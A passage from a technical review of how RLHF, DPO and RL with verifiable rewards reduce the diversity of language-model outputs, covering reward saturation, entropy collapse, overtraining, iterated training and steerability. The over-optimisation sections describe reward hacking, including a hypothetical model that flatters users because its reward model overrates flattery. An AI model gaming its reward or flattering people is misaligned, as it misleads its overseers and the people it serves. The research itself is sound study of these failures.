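Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, tried to collect as many different good answers to a question as possible by prompting the model to list every answer it could think of. Verbalised sampling did about as well as this prompt or worse, so they left it out of their main experiments.

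Their supporting tests used Llama 8B and GPT-4o. On 23 simple questions with a fixed set of answers, such as naming a country in North America, adding probabilities to the plain list raised the share of possibilities covered by 50 answers from 88.6% to 89.8% for Llama, but lowered it from 89.8% to 84.3% for GPT-4o. On 92 open-ended prompts with 200 answers each, adding probabilities lowered the score, which also takes quality into account, from 26.1% to 23.8% for Llama and from 24.8% to 19.6% for GPT-4o.

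The wording of the prompt affected the result. When Liu and colleagues used Zhang and colleagues' original instructions, asking for probabilities usually helped a little, but scores on the open-ended prompts stayed below those from Liu and colleagues' own plain list. They measured the quality of open-ended answers with a reward model from the Skywork project, whose preference data had some of the highest typicality rates in Zhang and colleagues' check. That model might score unusual answers too low, but this can't explain GPT-4o's result on the questions with fixed answers.

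Jang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o was no more accurate when it stated probabilities than when it listed draws in one response. The average error was 0.03 either way. When they asked for one draw at a time, the error was at least 0.43 with all eight prompts they tried, including one that pointed out the model's bias and one that gave it step-by-step instructions for sampling.

The main benefit seems to come from putting several answers in one response, where the model can take account of those it has already written. West and Potts saw the same effect when they asked for ten random numbers together. But Liu and colleagues found that quality declined as a list went on, and that answers from the list prompt were much shorter and generally worse than answers requested one at a time.

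### Lost, or not shown?

After DPO, verbalised sampling gave Tülu 3's poems about 67% of the base model's diversity, compared with 24% for separate requests. The trained model could evidently still write varied poems, but it rarely did so when asked for one at a time. This counts against the claim by Karouzos and colleagues that changes at inference time alone cannot address the loss. It is compatible with their finding that the narrowing is in the weights, because the weights determine the model's responses to every prompt, and training may have narrowed its responses to one kind of request much more than to another.

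The narrowing for single requests can be extreme. On some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4o's most likely answer was more than a million times as probable as its second. Restoring a 70/30 split would have required a sampling temperature of about 17, but the maximum available was 2. Yet the model gave the correct split when asked to describe it.

That success is less impressive than it sounds, because the prompt gave the model the 70% and the 30%. Opinion surveys are a better test of what a model has retained. When GPT-4o directly estimated how the public had answered 100 questions from American surveys, its error was 0.22, compared with 0.46 when it played 100 individual respondents in separate requests. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities, its averaged estimates closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web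 text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. When asked for one state at a time, it mostly named a few, such as California and Texas.

A model can accurately state how common each answer is without giving each answer that often, just as a pollster can report a split in public opinion without being undecided. Training can narrow this gap. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes training models to sample from the distributions they state, which reduced a similar error by a median of 0.18 on types of distribution absent from the training data.

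A high diversity score is also weaker evidence of recovery than a match with the base model's distribution. Asking for five jokes implies that they should differ, and a model can score well by avoiding repeats without returning to the base model's probabilities. The new prompt doesn't reverse any change in the model. Someone who asks for a single joke in a new conversation will probably still get the mugging joke, so this isn't dishabituation, in which the old stimulus would regain its effect.

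Prompting doesn't recover all of the lost variety either. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) tested trained models with some layers restored to their base-model weights. Given the same verbalised-sampling prompt, these hybrids gave more varied answers to open-ended questions than the fully trained models in all three model families tested. Their answers were still mostly correct.

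## What happens when the reward stops telling answers apart?

A preference for familiar text can make a model's answers less varied only while familiar answers score higher than the alternatives. During training, the gaps between scores often shrink, and some disappear. This is called reward saturation, but the term can also mean a training loss that has flattened or a reward that designers have deliberately capped. These three things can affect variety differently.

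### Tied scores

GRPO, one of the algorithms that GX-Chen and colleagues compared with their own, samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model attempts a sum four times and gets it right three times, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong one less likely. If all four answers are correct, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Tied scores therefore don't necessarily mean that the model has mastered the task.

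If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, a group of G answers ties, with every answer getting the same reward, with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of 16, that is about 0.003% when p is 0.5, 44% when p is 0.95 and 85% when p is 0.99. Ties therefore become common as a model improves. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University saw this in *DAPO* (2025) when they trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics with 16 answers per prompt. The number of prompts with only correct answers kept rising, which left fewer prompts in each batch to learn from and made the updates noisier.

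One remedy, dynamic sampling, discards prompts whose answers are all correct or all wrong and draws new prompts until the batch is full. Accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 42% to 50% when dynamic sampling was added as the last of several changes.

Scores from a reward model are decimals, so they rarely tie. GRPO also magnifies small gaps, because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Scores of 5.00, 5.00, 5.00 and 4.99 produce the same advantages as 1, 1, 1 and 0, even if the difference is only noise in the reward model. RLOO, the other standard algorithm in that comparison, subtracts an average without dividing, so its updates get weaker as the scores converge.

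### Near ties and slow learning

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on how much a model can learn from a prompt when its answers score almost alike. The limit applies to the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the weight change that raises expected reward fastest. For each prompt, the gradient can be no larger than a constant times the 2/3 power of the reward's standard deviation. If the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1,000, the limit falls by a factor of 100. The limit doesn't depend on the average reward, so a model can get stuck whether its answers are good or bad.

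The researchers were mainly concerned with bad answers. They used a benchmark of seven text tasks with two older models, GPT-2 and T5-base. For many prompts in three of the tasks, including NarrativeQA, which asks questions about passages of text, the average reward was low and the rewards barely varied. The pretrained models often continued the text instead of doing the task, so all their likely outputs scored about equally badly.

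Reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10 on NarrativeQA, compared with 0.54 when SFT came first. A higher learning rate, a higher sampling temperature and an entropy bonus each failed to improve on 0.10. SFT helps because its examples contain good answers that the model would hardly ever sample. After SFT on 1% of the examples for 40% of the usual steps, reinforcement learning still reached 96% of the reward it reached after full SFT.

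The rewards in that study did not come from human feedback, but *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to reward models. Developers mostly judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly, which doesn't measure how far apart it scores the two answers. For example, a reward model that scored the mugging joke 0.001 above the cold brew joke would agree with most raters, but training on it would hardly change how often a language model told each joke.

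The researchers built a reward model like this on purpose. They let an existing reward model stand in for human preferences, then compressed the gaps between its scores without changing their order. They also trained five less accurate reward models on the stand-in's verdicts, and put all the scores on a common scale. This is how four of the seven resulting rewards compare, when they score answers by Pythia-2.8B, the language model that the researchers then trained:

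| Reward | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on pairs of Pythia's own answers | 0.630 | 66% |
| Trained on pairs from an existing collection | 0.314 | 59% |
| The stand-in for human preferences | 0.256 | 100% |
| The stand-in with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

The model's answers, as judged by the stand-in, improved much more slowly when it was trained with the compressed version than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, a less accurate reward model even worked better than the stand-in. After one pass, improvement correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the scores and at −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers, though these correlations come from only a handful of rewards. Accuracy matters more in longer runs, where an inaccurate reward can keep rising while the answers get worse.

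The variance depends on the language model as well as the reward model. Razin and colleagues show that a reward model can separate one model's answers well and another's hardly at all. A reward model could also become worse at separating a single model's answers during training, because those answers change while the reward model stays fixed. The language model would then learn less and less, even though any given joke would still get the same score.

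### A flat preference loss

A reward model's training can also saturate. The model minimises the loss −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The slope of this loss has size 1 − σ(Δ), which is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and about 0.007 when the preferred answer leads by five points. A pair that the model already ranks that confidently therefore changes it very little.

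The language model is still trained on the full five-point difference. Even with β = 1, that difference multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by 148 at the optimum. So a reward model can have almost nothing left to learn from a pair of answers and still push a language model strongly towards one of them.

DPO applies the same loss directly to the language model. Δ is then β times the change in the log-odds between the preferred and the rejected answer since training began. With β = 0.1, the slope falls to 0.007 only after the log-odds have risen by 50, which multiplies the odds by about 5 × 10²¹. The model is therefore very far from the reference model by the time the loss is flat.

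Disagreement among raters can stop the movement much earlier. If the data contain 60 votes for the mugging joke and 40 for the cold brew joke, the opposing pushes cancel at Δ = 0.41, where the loss is still far from flat. But with a single verdict on a pair, nothing in the loss stops the gap from growing.

### Capped rewards

Developers sometimes want the reward to level off. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a reward that rises quickly at first and then approaches a ceiling. Their version is

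shaped reward = σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of an answer from the reference model. In Bradley-Terry terms, this is the probability that a rater who agreed with the reward model would prefer the new answer to the reference one. An answer that goes from level with the reference to one point ahead gains 0.23. One that goes from five points ahead to six gains only 0.004.

The researchers trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO and compared the results with the SFT version on a standard benchmark. Training on the raw score gave a win rate of 0.1% after adjusting for length, while training on the shaped reward gave 70.8%. But putting a ceiling on the reward doesn't always work. Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running average gave a win rate of 0%, perhaps because those limits rise along with the average.

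Fu and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to PPO's critic, a model that learns to predict rewards and becomes unreliable when they get very large. The shaped reward made less difference under GRPO, which has no critic. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which would widen the compressed gaps again and may partly explain the smaller difference.

Their tests measured quality rather than output diversity, but the formula for the optimum shows how a cap on the reward could affect diversity. At their setting of β = 0.005, a one-point lead in the raw score multiplies the odds between two answers by e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷. If the two answers score five and six points above the reference, the shaped reward multiplies their odds by only 2.3. A cap could preserve much of the variety among very good answers, but it would do little for answers near the reference's level, where a one-point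 lead still multiplies the odds by about 10²⁰.

### Does saturation itself reduce variety?

When all the answers to a prompt get the same reward, the reward doesn't make any of them more likely than another. One joke can come to dominate the model's answers only while rewards differ, even if they differ only between good jokes and botched ones, as in Sinha and colleagues' account.

Reward saturation slows further change in the model but doesn't by itself reduce variety. Once its answers all get the same score, the model keeps whatever variety it had at that point.

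Answers with the same score aren't necessarily similar. A model can write 16 correct solutions to a problem by different methods, or 16 unrelated continuations of a story that all fail to answer the question. But 16 copies of one answer must get the same score. *DAPO* treats tied scores and the loss of entropy as separate problems, with dynamic sampling for the first and a different change to the algorithm for the second.

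The answers to a tied prompt can still change for other reasons. A KL penalty still acts when the advantages are zero, pulling the model back towards the reference model's odds. If the reference model was more varied, this would restore some variety, at least until the scores separate again. *DAPO* had removed this penalty. Updates from other prompts also change the same weights, so a model could keep narrowing on a prompt that no longer contributes to its training.

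### Can a narrow model get stuck?

Saturation might keep a model from regaining variety in its answers, although it doesn't cause the loss. Similar answers earn similar scores, which give little signal for training to push the model toward different answers.

Suppose a model tells the mugging joke 99.9% of the time and the cold brew joke 0.1% of the time, and a new reward model scores the cold brew joke 1 and the mugging joke 0. Only 1.6% of groups of 16 samples contain a cold brew joke. In the other 98.4%, every joke scores 0, so the model learns nothing from them. When a group contains a single cold brew joke, GRPO gives it a large advantage, about +3.9, so the model can eventually learn to prefer it. But the model has to sample that joke first, which takes longer the less varied its jokes are.

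In the more typical case of lost variety, both jokes score equally. Sampling the cold brew joke more often wouldn't help then, because it would tie with the mugging joke every time. The reward is no higher for telling both, so the model's lack of a signal to vary its answers isn't really a result of saturation.

Razin and colleagues noted in 2023 that gradients also vanish when a model's output is almost certain, but thought this unlikely to matter because language models are rarely that certain. That seems right for long answers if only exact matches count as the same answer. It is less convincing for short answers, because GPT-4o's most probable answer was sometimes a million times as probable as its second. Different answers can also get the same reward, and *DAPO* reports that the sampled answers in some groups were nearly identical.

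One way to test for a loop is to vary the sampling more and see whether the signal returns. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes a method that adjusts the sampling temperature for each prompt according to its history, to recover a signal from prompts that have stopped giving one. Accuracy in mathematics improved, both on average and when the most common of several answers counted, so the model could apparently still produce some useful alternatives. A higher temperature didn't help in the 2023 experiments, probably because those models had few good answers to find.

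Other researchers change which prompts the model sees, or how much weight the rare successes get:

- *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that dynamic sampling tends to throw away the hardest prompts along with the easiest, which biases training towards problems of middling difficulty. Its own method adapts the amount of sampling to the prompt, so that a hard one can still yield a mixture of right and wrong answers.
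- *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling but increases the advantage of rare correct answers to hard prompts.
- *Prompt replay* (2026) reuses prompts that recently gave a strong signal. Accuracy rose faster at first but ended up about where it would have been anyway.
- No Prompt Left Behind, which *Where Groups Split* (2026) cites, sets out to exploit tied prompts instead of discarding them, by using entropy to shape the advantages.

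Dynamic sampling may not always help. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that it used more computation without improving accuracy. However, that paper describes dynamic sampling as removing correct answers from a group, while the original method removes whole prompts, so the paper may have tested a different method.

These methods mostly aim to recover information about which answers are correct, not to keep several correct answers in use.

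### A reward that does fade

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) wanted to know why people get used to good fortune and compare themselves with others, even though both habits make them less happy. In *The pursuit of happiness*, they studied simulated agents whose rewards could lose value through repetition, unlike the scores from an ordinary reward model.

In the main experiments, an agent moved around a small grid looking for food, which was worth 1 point. It learned a value Q for each action in each square, usually took the action with the highest value, and occasionally moved at random. The reward it learned from was

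w₁ · r + w₂ · (r − Q) + w₃ · (r − ρ)

where r is the points actually earned and the weights w set the importance of each term. The middle term represents habituation, because food that the agent has come to expect brings less reward than food that surprises it. The last term compares the points with an aspiration level ρ. The researchers searched for the best settings for each kind of agent and judged all of them by the points they earned:

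| Learns from | Food stays put | Food moves every 1,250 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Points only | 1,322 | 840 |
| Expectation only | 1,447 | 1,483 |
| Comparison only | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Expectation and comparison | 2,067 | 2,846 |

The columns cover lifetimes of different lengths, so figures can be compared only within a column. When the food stayed in one place, the fading reward made little difference compared with the large variation between runs. Most of the improvement came from comparison, which made squares without food look disappointing and encouraged the agent to try new ones.

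Expectation helped more when the food moved. In a simplified version with four squares, the agent that learned from points alone came to value the food square at about 100 and stayed there long after the food had gone. The agent with both extra terms valued the square at only about 1, so it left quickly.

These rewards could also do harm. When aspirations were too high, every familiar square looked bad and the agent learned poor routes. In a larger grid, where reaching the food sent the agent to another square, some comparison agents began to avoid the food. Adding the expectation term prevented this. In a task with ten options of almost equal value, comparison earned no extra points and only lowered the reward the agents experienced. The expectation term made little difference in tasks of this kind, which are the closest to a language model choosing one answer to a prompt.

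If RLHF worked like this, the mugging joke's score would fall each time the model told it. That would reduce the joke's lead over the alternatives and, if anything, make the model more varied. Habituation to the reward would therefore tend to counteract mode collapse, so it is unlikely to be the cause.

Reinforcement learning does have something like the expectation term. PPO subtracts its critic's prediction from the reward, while GRPO subtracts the group's average. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer then beats the average by 0.75 when the model gets the problem right 25% of the time, but by only 0.05 when the model gets it right 95% of the time.

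But this baseline is the same for every answer to a prompt, so subtracting it doesn't change which answers the training favours. Dubey and colleagues subtract a separate expectation for each action, which changes the values the agent learns. The baseline also doesn't produce the recovery that psychologists look for in habituation. A pause in training leaves the weights and scores unchanged, so the next correct answer would again beat the average by 0.05.

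## Does more reward training keep narrowing behaviour?

The scores from an ordinary reward model don't fade with repetition, but each further update could still leave the language model a little less varied. The loss of variety may therefore depend on how much training the model gets, measured either by the number of updates in one training run or by the number of rounds in which developers gather new data and train again.

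### Most of the entropy goes early

The most detailed measurements of a single run come from reasoning models. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, on mathematics and programming problems with verifiable rewards. They used no KL penalty and tracked the average entropy of each model's next-token probabilities. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in test scores came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. By update 800, the figures were 94% and 93%.

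The researchers found that one formula fitted the whole course of training:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

R is the test score, H is the entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and set of training data. As in the Vendi score, the exponential turns entropy into an effective number of choices, here the number of tokens the model is choosing among at each step. If a were 10 and b were 60, to take made-up values, a model would score 40% when it typically chose between two tokens and reach its maximum, b − a or 50%, when it had no choice left. For the Qwen2.5 models, a fit to the first 36 training steps predicted the scores over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

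Cui and colleagues describe this as trading entropy for performance, but a good fit doesn't establish that, because two quantities that both change quickly and then level off will often fit each other well. The same team ran a better test by restraining the updates that lower entropy most, to keep entropy high and see whether scores improved. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running the method, one version held entropy at more than ten times the level where ordinary GRPO flattened out. The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 45.8 to 52.2 for a model with 32 billion weights, and from 38.6 to 40.6 for one with 7 billion.

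The loss of entropy therefore probably did hold the larger model back. But the result did not fit the formula, which predicts a lower score at the higher entropy. Cui and colleagues claim the relation only for training without such interventions, and they add that other models and other kinds of data have shown different patterns.

Entropy can also rise too far. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes training that becomes unstable because the model's choices are too random. In its example, stock openings such as "so" and "let" replaced more varied words such as "wait" and "perhaps" between steps 80 and 200, which the paper interprets as a sign of exploding entropy. Token entropy is therefore an unreliable guide to output diversity. Variety in wording and variety in meaning can also change in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues found that wording became more uniform on nearly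 all tasks during Olmo 3's final stage of reinforcement learning, although the Think model's answers became slightly more varied in meaning.

Entropy in Cui's runs falls quickly at first and then slowly, much like a response during habituation. But many processes follow that curve. A habituated response also usually recovers when the stimulus stops, and nothing in the training method would restore entropy if training paused.

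### Why updates to likely tokens lower entropy

Cui and colleagues explain the fall with a formula for how one small update changes entropy:

change in entropy ≈ −η · Cov( log π(y), π(y) · A(y) )

Here η is the step size and A(y) is the advantage of output y. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Entropy therefore falls when better-than-average outputs are already likely, and rises when they are rare.

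A model might tell the mugging joke 90% of the time and the cold brew joke 10% of the time. If only the mugging joke earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.9, and the advantages are +0.1 for the mugging joke and −0.9 for the cold brew joke. Multiplying these by the jokes' probabilities gives +0.09 and −0.09, so the mugging joke becomes more likely and entropy falls. If only the cold brew joke earns the reward, the signs reverse. Entropy then rises until the two jokes are equally common, and falls as the cold brew joke becomes more common still.

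The number of rewards that a model has received doesn't appear in the formula. What matters is which outputs earn them.

The derivation assumes that each output has its own adjustable number, which isn't true of a language model, so the researchers tested whether its result still held while training Qwen2.5-7B. The covariance and the fall in entropy were both large at first and then shrank along similar curves. The covariance stayed positive, which is why entropy kept falling. The covariance was higher on easy problems, where the model's likely answers are mostly right.

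A safeguard in the training algorithm can add to this narrowing. PPO and many versions of GRPO stop reinforcing a token within a batch once its probability has grown by a set proportion, often 20%. A token at 1% can therefore gain only 0.2 percentage points, while a token at 50% can gain 10. *DAPO* raised this upper limit to protect entropy, and *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) lists the change among the remedies for entropy collapse.

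### Training past the point of improvement

If easy problems lower entropy most, a long run should do more and more of its narrowing on problems that the model can already solve. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tested this idea. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They took Qwen2.5-Math-7B through about 7,500 mathematics problems 20 times, with eight attempts at each problem on each pass. These are the averages on two harder benchmarks, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath:

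| Passes through the data | Correct at a single attempt | Correct at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| 5 | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| 20 | 37.7% | 70.6% |

The first five passes raised single-attempt accuracy by about 11 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.5 points. The next 15 raised accuracy by 0.4 points and lowered pass@256 by another 4.6. Pass@256 fell more slowly per pass in this second stage, but it kept falling long after accuracy had nearly stopped improving.

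By the end, problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts made up 64% of the training weight, up from 16%. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining, meaning updates on a problem that has little left to contribute to the measure of interest. If the model solves a problem with probability p, raising p improves pass@k at the rate

k · (1 − p)^(k − 1)

which becomes tiny once p is well above zero. If the model gets one attempt in eight right, its true success rate may be about 1/8, and it would then almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts. By this measure, even a single success makes further training on the problem nearly useless.

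A single success could be luck, but this weakens the argument only slightly. A model with a 1% success rate gets at least one of eight attempts right about 8% of the time, and its pass@256 is 92%, which leaves some room for improvement.

The researchers then trained separate models, each on only the problems with a given number of successes (zero, one, four or eight) in eight attempts. Training on the problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Training on problems with at least one success generally lowered pass@256, and the drop grew with the number of successes.

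GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, so this experiment needed an algorithm that still learns from these tied groups. REINFORCE, the basic method that Chen and colleagues used, gives +1 to each correct answer and −1 to each wrong one without subtracting the group's average. When all eight attempts are correct, the updates cancel out over many batches, but each batch still strengthens the solutions it happens to contain. Chance could therefore narrow the mix of solutions even though they all earn the same reward.

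This can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO also lost coverage. Its pass@256 fell from 96.2% to 93.0% on MATH-500, an easier benchmark, and from 53.3% to 46.7% on a 2025 competition, though the second drop is only two problems out of 30.

Training also taught the model to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Most of these gains came in the early passes, while the model lost the ability to solve a growing number of other problems. Yue and colleagues reported a falling total, but larger losses could be masking similar gains.

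Chen and colleagues' remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating, weights each problem by how much it could still add to pass@k, given its number of successes so far. With k = 256, a problem with no successes gets a weight of 8.73, one with a single success gets 0.27, and problems with more successes get almost none. For the main tests, Chen and colleagues used k = 16, which spreads the weight more evenly, and combined the method with an existing one that gives less weight to positive rewards. On OlympiadBench, pass@256 stayed at the base model's 78.5%, compared with 68.7% after REINFORCE. Single-attempt accuracy was 37.1%, below GRPO's 39.6%.

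Stopping early achieved much of this more simply. With the existing method alone, stopping after five passes instead of 20 raised pass@256 on OlympiadBench from 73.7% to 77.4% and lowered single-attempt accuracy by about two points.

All of these results come from one model and one set of training problems. Pass@256 also counts a problem as solved whether the model has one way of solving it or ten, so it would not detect narrowing that left the model with only one working method.

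### How far this carries over to human preferences

The covariance argument applies to rewards from any source. If raters favour typical text, as Zhang and colleagues propose, likely answers tend to have high advantages from the first update, and entropy falls under that condition.

The measurements carry over less well to RLHF. A verifiable reward treats all correct answers alike, whereas a reward model nearly always scores one good joke slightly above another, so training can keep favouring fewer jokes even after all of them are good. That suggests more narrowing. But RLHF usually includes a KL penalty, which Cui's and Chen's teams left out of their runs. With a penalty, training approaches a fixed optimum, so narrowing should eventually level off, though possibly at a very narrow distribution. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual reverse KL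 penalty itself speeds up the loss of variety, and that without a penalty nothing prevents it.

Verifiable rewards do not always narrow a model much either. The Olmo 3 models trained by reinforcement learning alone kept 93% of the base model's variety. The preference-training studies described earlier mostly compared models before and after a stage, so they do not provide a curve like Cui's. It is reasonable to expect a long RLHF run to keep narrowing a model, but not to expect 73% of the loss to occur in the first twelfth of training.

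Cui and colleagues chose mathematics and code partly to avoid reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in the reward. Reward hacking is a central problem in long training on human preferences.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect throughout training, so they used a large reward model instead and called its scores "gold". They used this model to label which answer in each pair was better, and trained much smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained a language model against a small reward model and tracked the scores from both reward models.

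Imagine a chart with distance from the starting model along the bottom. The small model's score keeps rising. The gold score rises with it at first, more and more slowly, reaches a peak and then declines. Everything to the right of that peak is over-optimisation. For reinforcement learning, the gold score fitted

gold score = d · (s − t · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and s and t are fitted constants. The peak comes where log d = s/t − 1, and the score is back where it started when log d = s/t. The second distance is always e, or about 2.7, times the first. Without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly as the square of the number of updates, so d grew roughly in proportion to them. If the formula holds that far, a run that reaches its best point after 1,000 updates would have lost all its improvement by about 2,700.

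Quality probably declined because the language model learned to produce kinds of answers that the small reward model consistently scored too high. Random errors in the reward model can't easily explain the decline, because Gao and colleagues show that simple independent noise would slow the rise in quality without reversing it.

Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced over-optimisation. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given KL distance from the starting model, and acted much like stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Larger language models gained less from the training but did not over-optimise more.

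Later work finds the same pattern in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for DPO and two related methods, in models with 1 to 6.9 billion weights. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes performance that rises and then falls as the model moves away from its reference. Researchers are still studying how far to train, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how the best distance from the reference depends on the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model.

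Over-optimisation is different from saturation. At the peak of the gold curve, the small reward model's score is still rising, so the reward model can still give the language model's answers different scores, but it bases them on the wrong qualities.

Over-optimisation is also different from narrowing, which the chart doesn't show. If the reward model overrates flattery, a model could over-optimise and stay varied by telling a hundred different jokes that all begin by flattering the user. It could also narrow without over-optimising, by settling on one joke that people do like best. The two may often occur together, because both get worse as the model moves away from its starting point, but a fall in quality is not evidence that variety has fallen too.

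### Repeated rounds of preference training

Developers can retrain the reward model on the language model's latest answers, which corrects some of the reward model's errors that the language model has learned to exploit. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a small language model, Pythia-410M, and again used a large reward model in place of people. Each round added 6,000 steps of PPO and comparisons on 1,000 prompts.

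Repeating the training over several rounds helped. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. When the language model restarted from its SFT version each round, the score stayed positive in later rounds even at high KL divergence. Combining the comparisons from every round worked best, though most methods gained little after the third round.

Results depended heavily on which language model each round started from. Runs that started each round with the model from the round before over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not get above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues blame this on falling entropy caused by the prolonged training.

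That would be direct evidence that narrowing builds up over rounds, but they report only gold scores, KL divergence and the gap between the two reward models, not entropy or output diversity. The failed runs also began each round with a model that had already learned bad behaviour, which could explain the result without any loss of variety. In the runs that restarted from the SFT model, narrowing couldn't build up in the weights.

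Studies of repeated DPO measured variety, but they didn't use human preferences. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on general knowledge, mathematics and programming. In each round, the latest model wrote 50 answers to each problem, and an automatic check sorted them into right and wrong. They then trained the next model by SFT on the right answers, by DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers, or by alternating the two.

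Accuracy generally improved for four or five rounds, then levelled off or slipped. For example, Mistral-7B went from 62% to 73% on school mathematics with the alternating method. Meanwhile, the solutions became less varied, and performance fell on problems unlike those in training. Each round started from the previous model, so this is the clearest sign here of narrowing that accumulates. But Wu and colleagues changed the data as well as the number of updates, so the cause could be the model's increasingly uniform answers rather than repeated training itself.

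*DIVE* (2025) gives similar evidence. Its method for preserving variety in repeated self-training beat the ordinary method on six diversity measures in every round, and the lead grew with the number of rounds. The growing lead alone doesn't show how much variety the ordinary method lost.

### Model collapse

Training on a model's own answers can reduce variety even without a reward. Researchers call this model collapse, which is easily confused with mode collapse. *The Curse of Recursion*, by Shumailov and colleagues, describes how models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the rare cases in the original data.

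Sampling error alone can make models lose variety. Suppose a model tells a particular joke about cold brew 1% of the time, and developers train its successor on 100 of its jokes. There is a 37% chance that the sample leaves out that joke. If it does, and the successor copies its examples exactly, the successor will never tell the joke, and neither will any model trained on its output. Keeping some of the original human jokes in every round of training would prevent the loss.

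Repeated preference training differs from model collapse because people judge the answers or a check tests them in each round, so a rare answer that scores well can become more common. But both processes draw on the model's own output. Wu and colleagues' repeated SFT is close to the process that causes model collapse, with an added filter for correctness. The two processes can also reinforce each other. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that uniform answers from preference-trained models can contribute to model collapse when developers use them as training data.

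### Can a model lose the ability to learn?

Long training can also damage a neural network's ability to learn from new data. This is called loss of plasticity, and it is separate from any loss of variety in the network's output. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) showed it in networks that learned a long series of tasks, such as telling one pair of image categories apart and then another. Eventually the networks learned new tasks no better than a much simpler network would.

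This could look like habituation, because the response to the same training signal would keep shrinking. It would be less specific, though, because the network would also respond weakly to new signals. Wolf and colleagues' models may have got stuck for this reason, but low entropy or bad habits from earlier rounds could equally explain it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to give a heavily trained model and a fresh one the same new data and compare how fast they learn.

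None of the preference-training experiments described here made that comparison. Two earlier results suggest that models can still learn well after ordinary amounts of training. A second round of SFT restored some of the Olmo 3 Think model's variety, and Skobelev and colleagues brought four finished chat models close to human variety on opinion surveys. A fresh model might have learned faster, but these models clearly still responded to new data.

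## Does one-sided training make a model harder to steer?

A heavily trained model can still learn from new examples, but most users can't retrain it. They can only change the prompt, so steerability matters most to them.

A model can give narrow answers by default and still be steerable. It might always suggest recipes with meat when nobody has mentioned diet, yet switch as soon as the user says she is vegan. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes default collapse, in which answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one view, from steerability loss, in which explicit instructions to take another view work less well. Most of the studies described so far used neutral prompts, so they can't show whether a model only favours one view or can no longer express the other.

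### Training on one side of a disagreement

Dierking and colleagues used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. One asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The two answers represent opposite ends of one of six dimensions that the social psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare cultures, such as individualism versus collectivism.

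For each dimension, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model towards each pole, which makes 12 runs. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1. Every training prompt was neutral and listed both answers. For testing, they held back all questions on work and family, and a third of those on other topics.

At checkpoints during training, they tested three things:

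- Default: which answer does the model choose when the prompt names no view?
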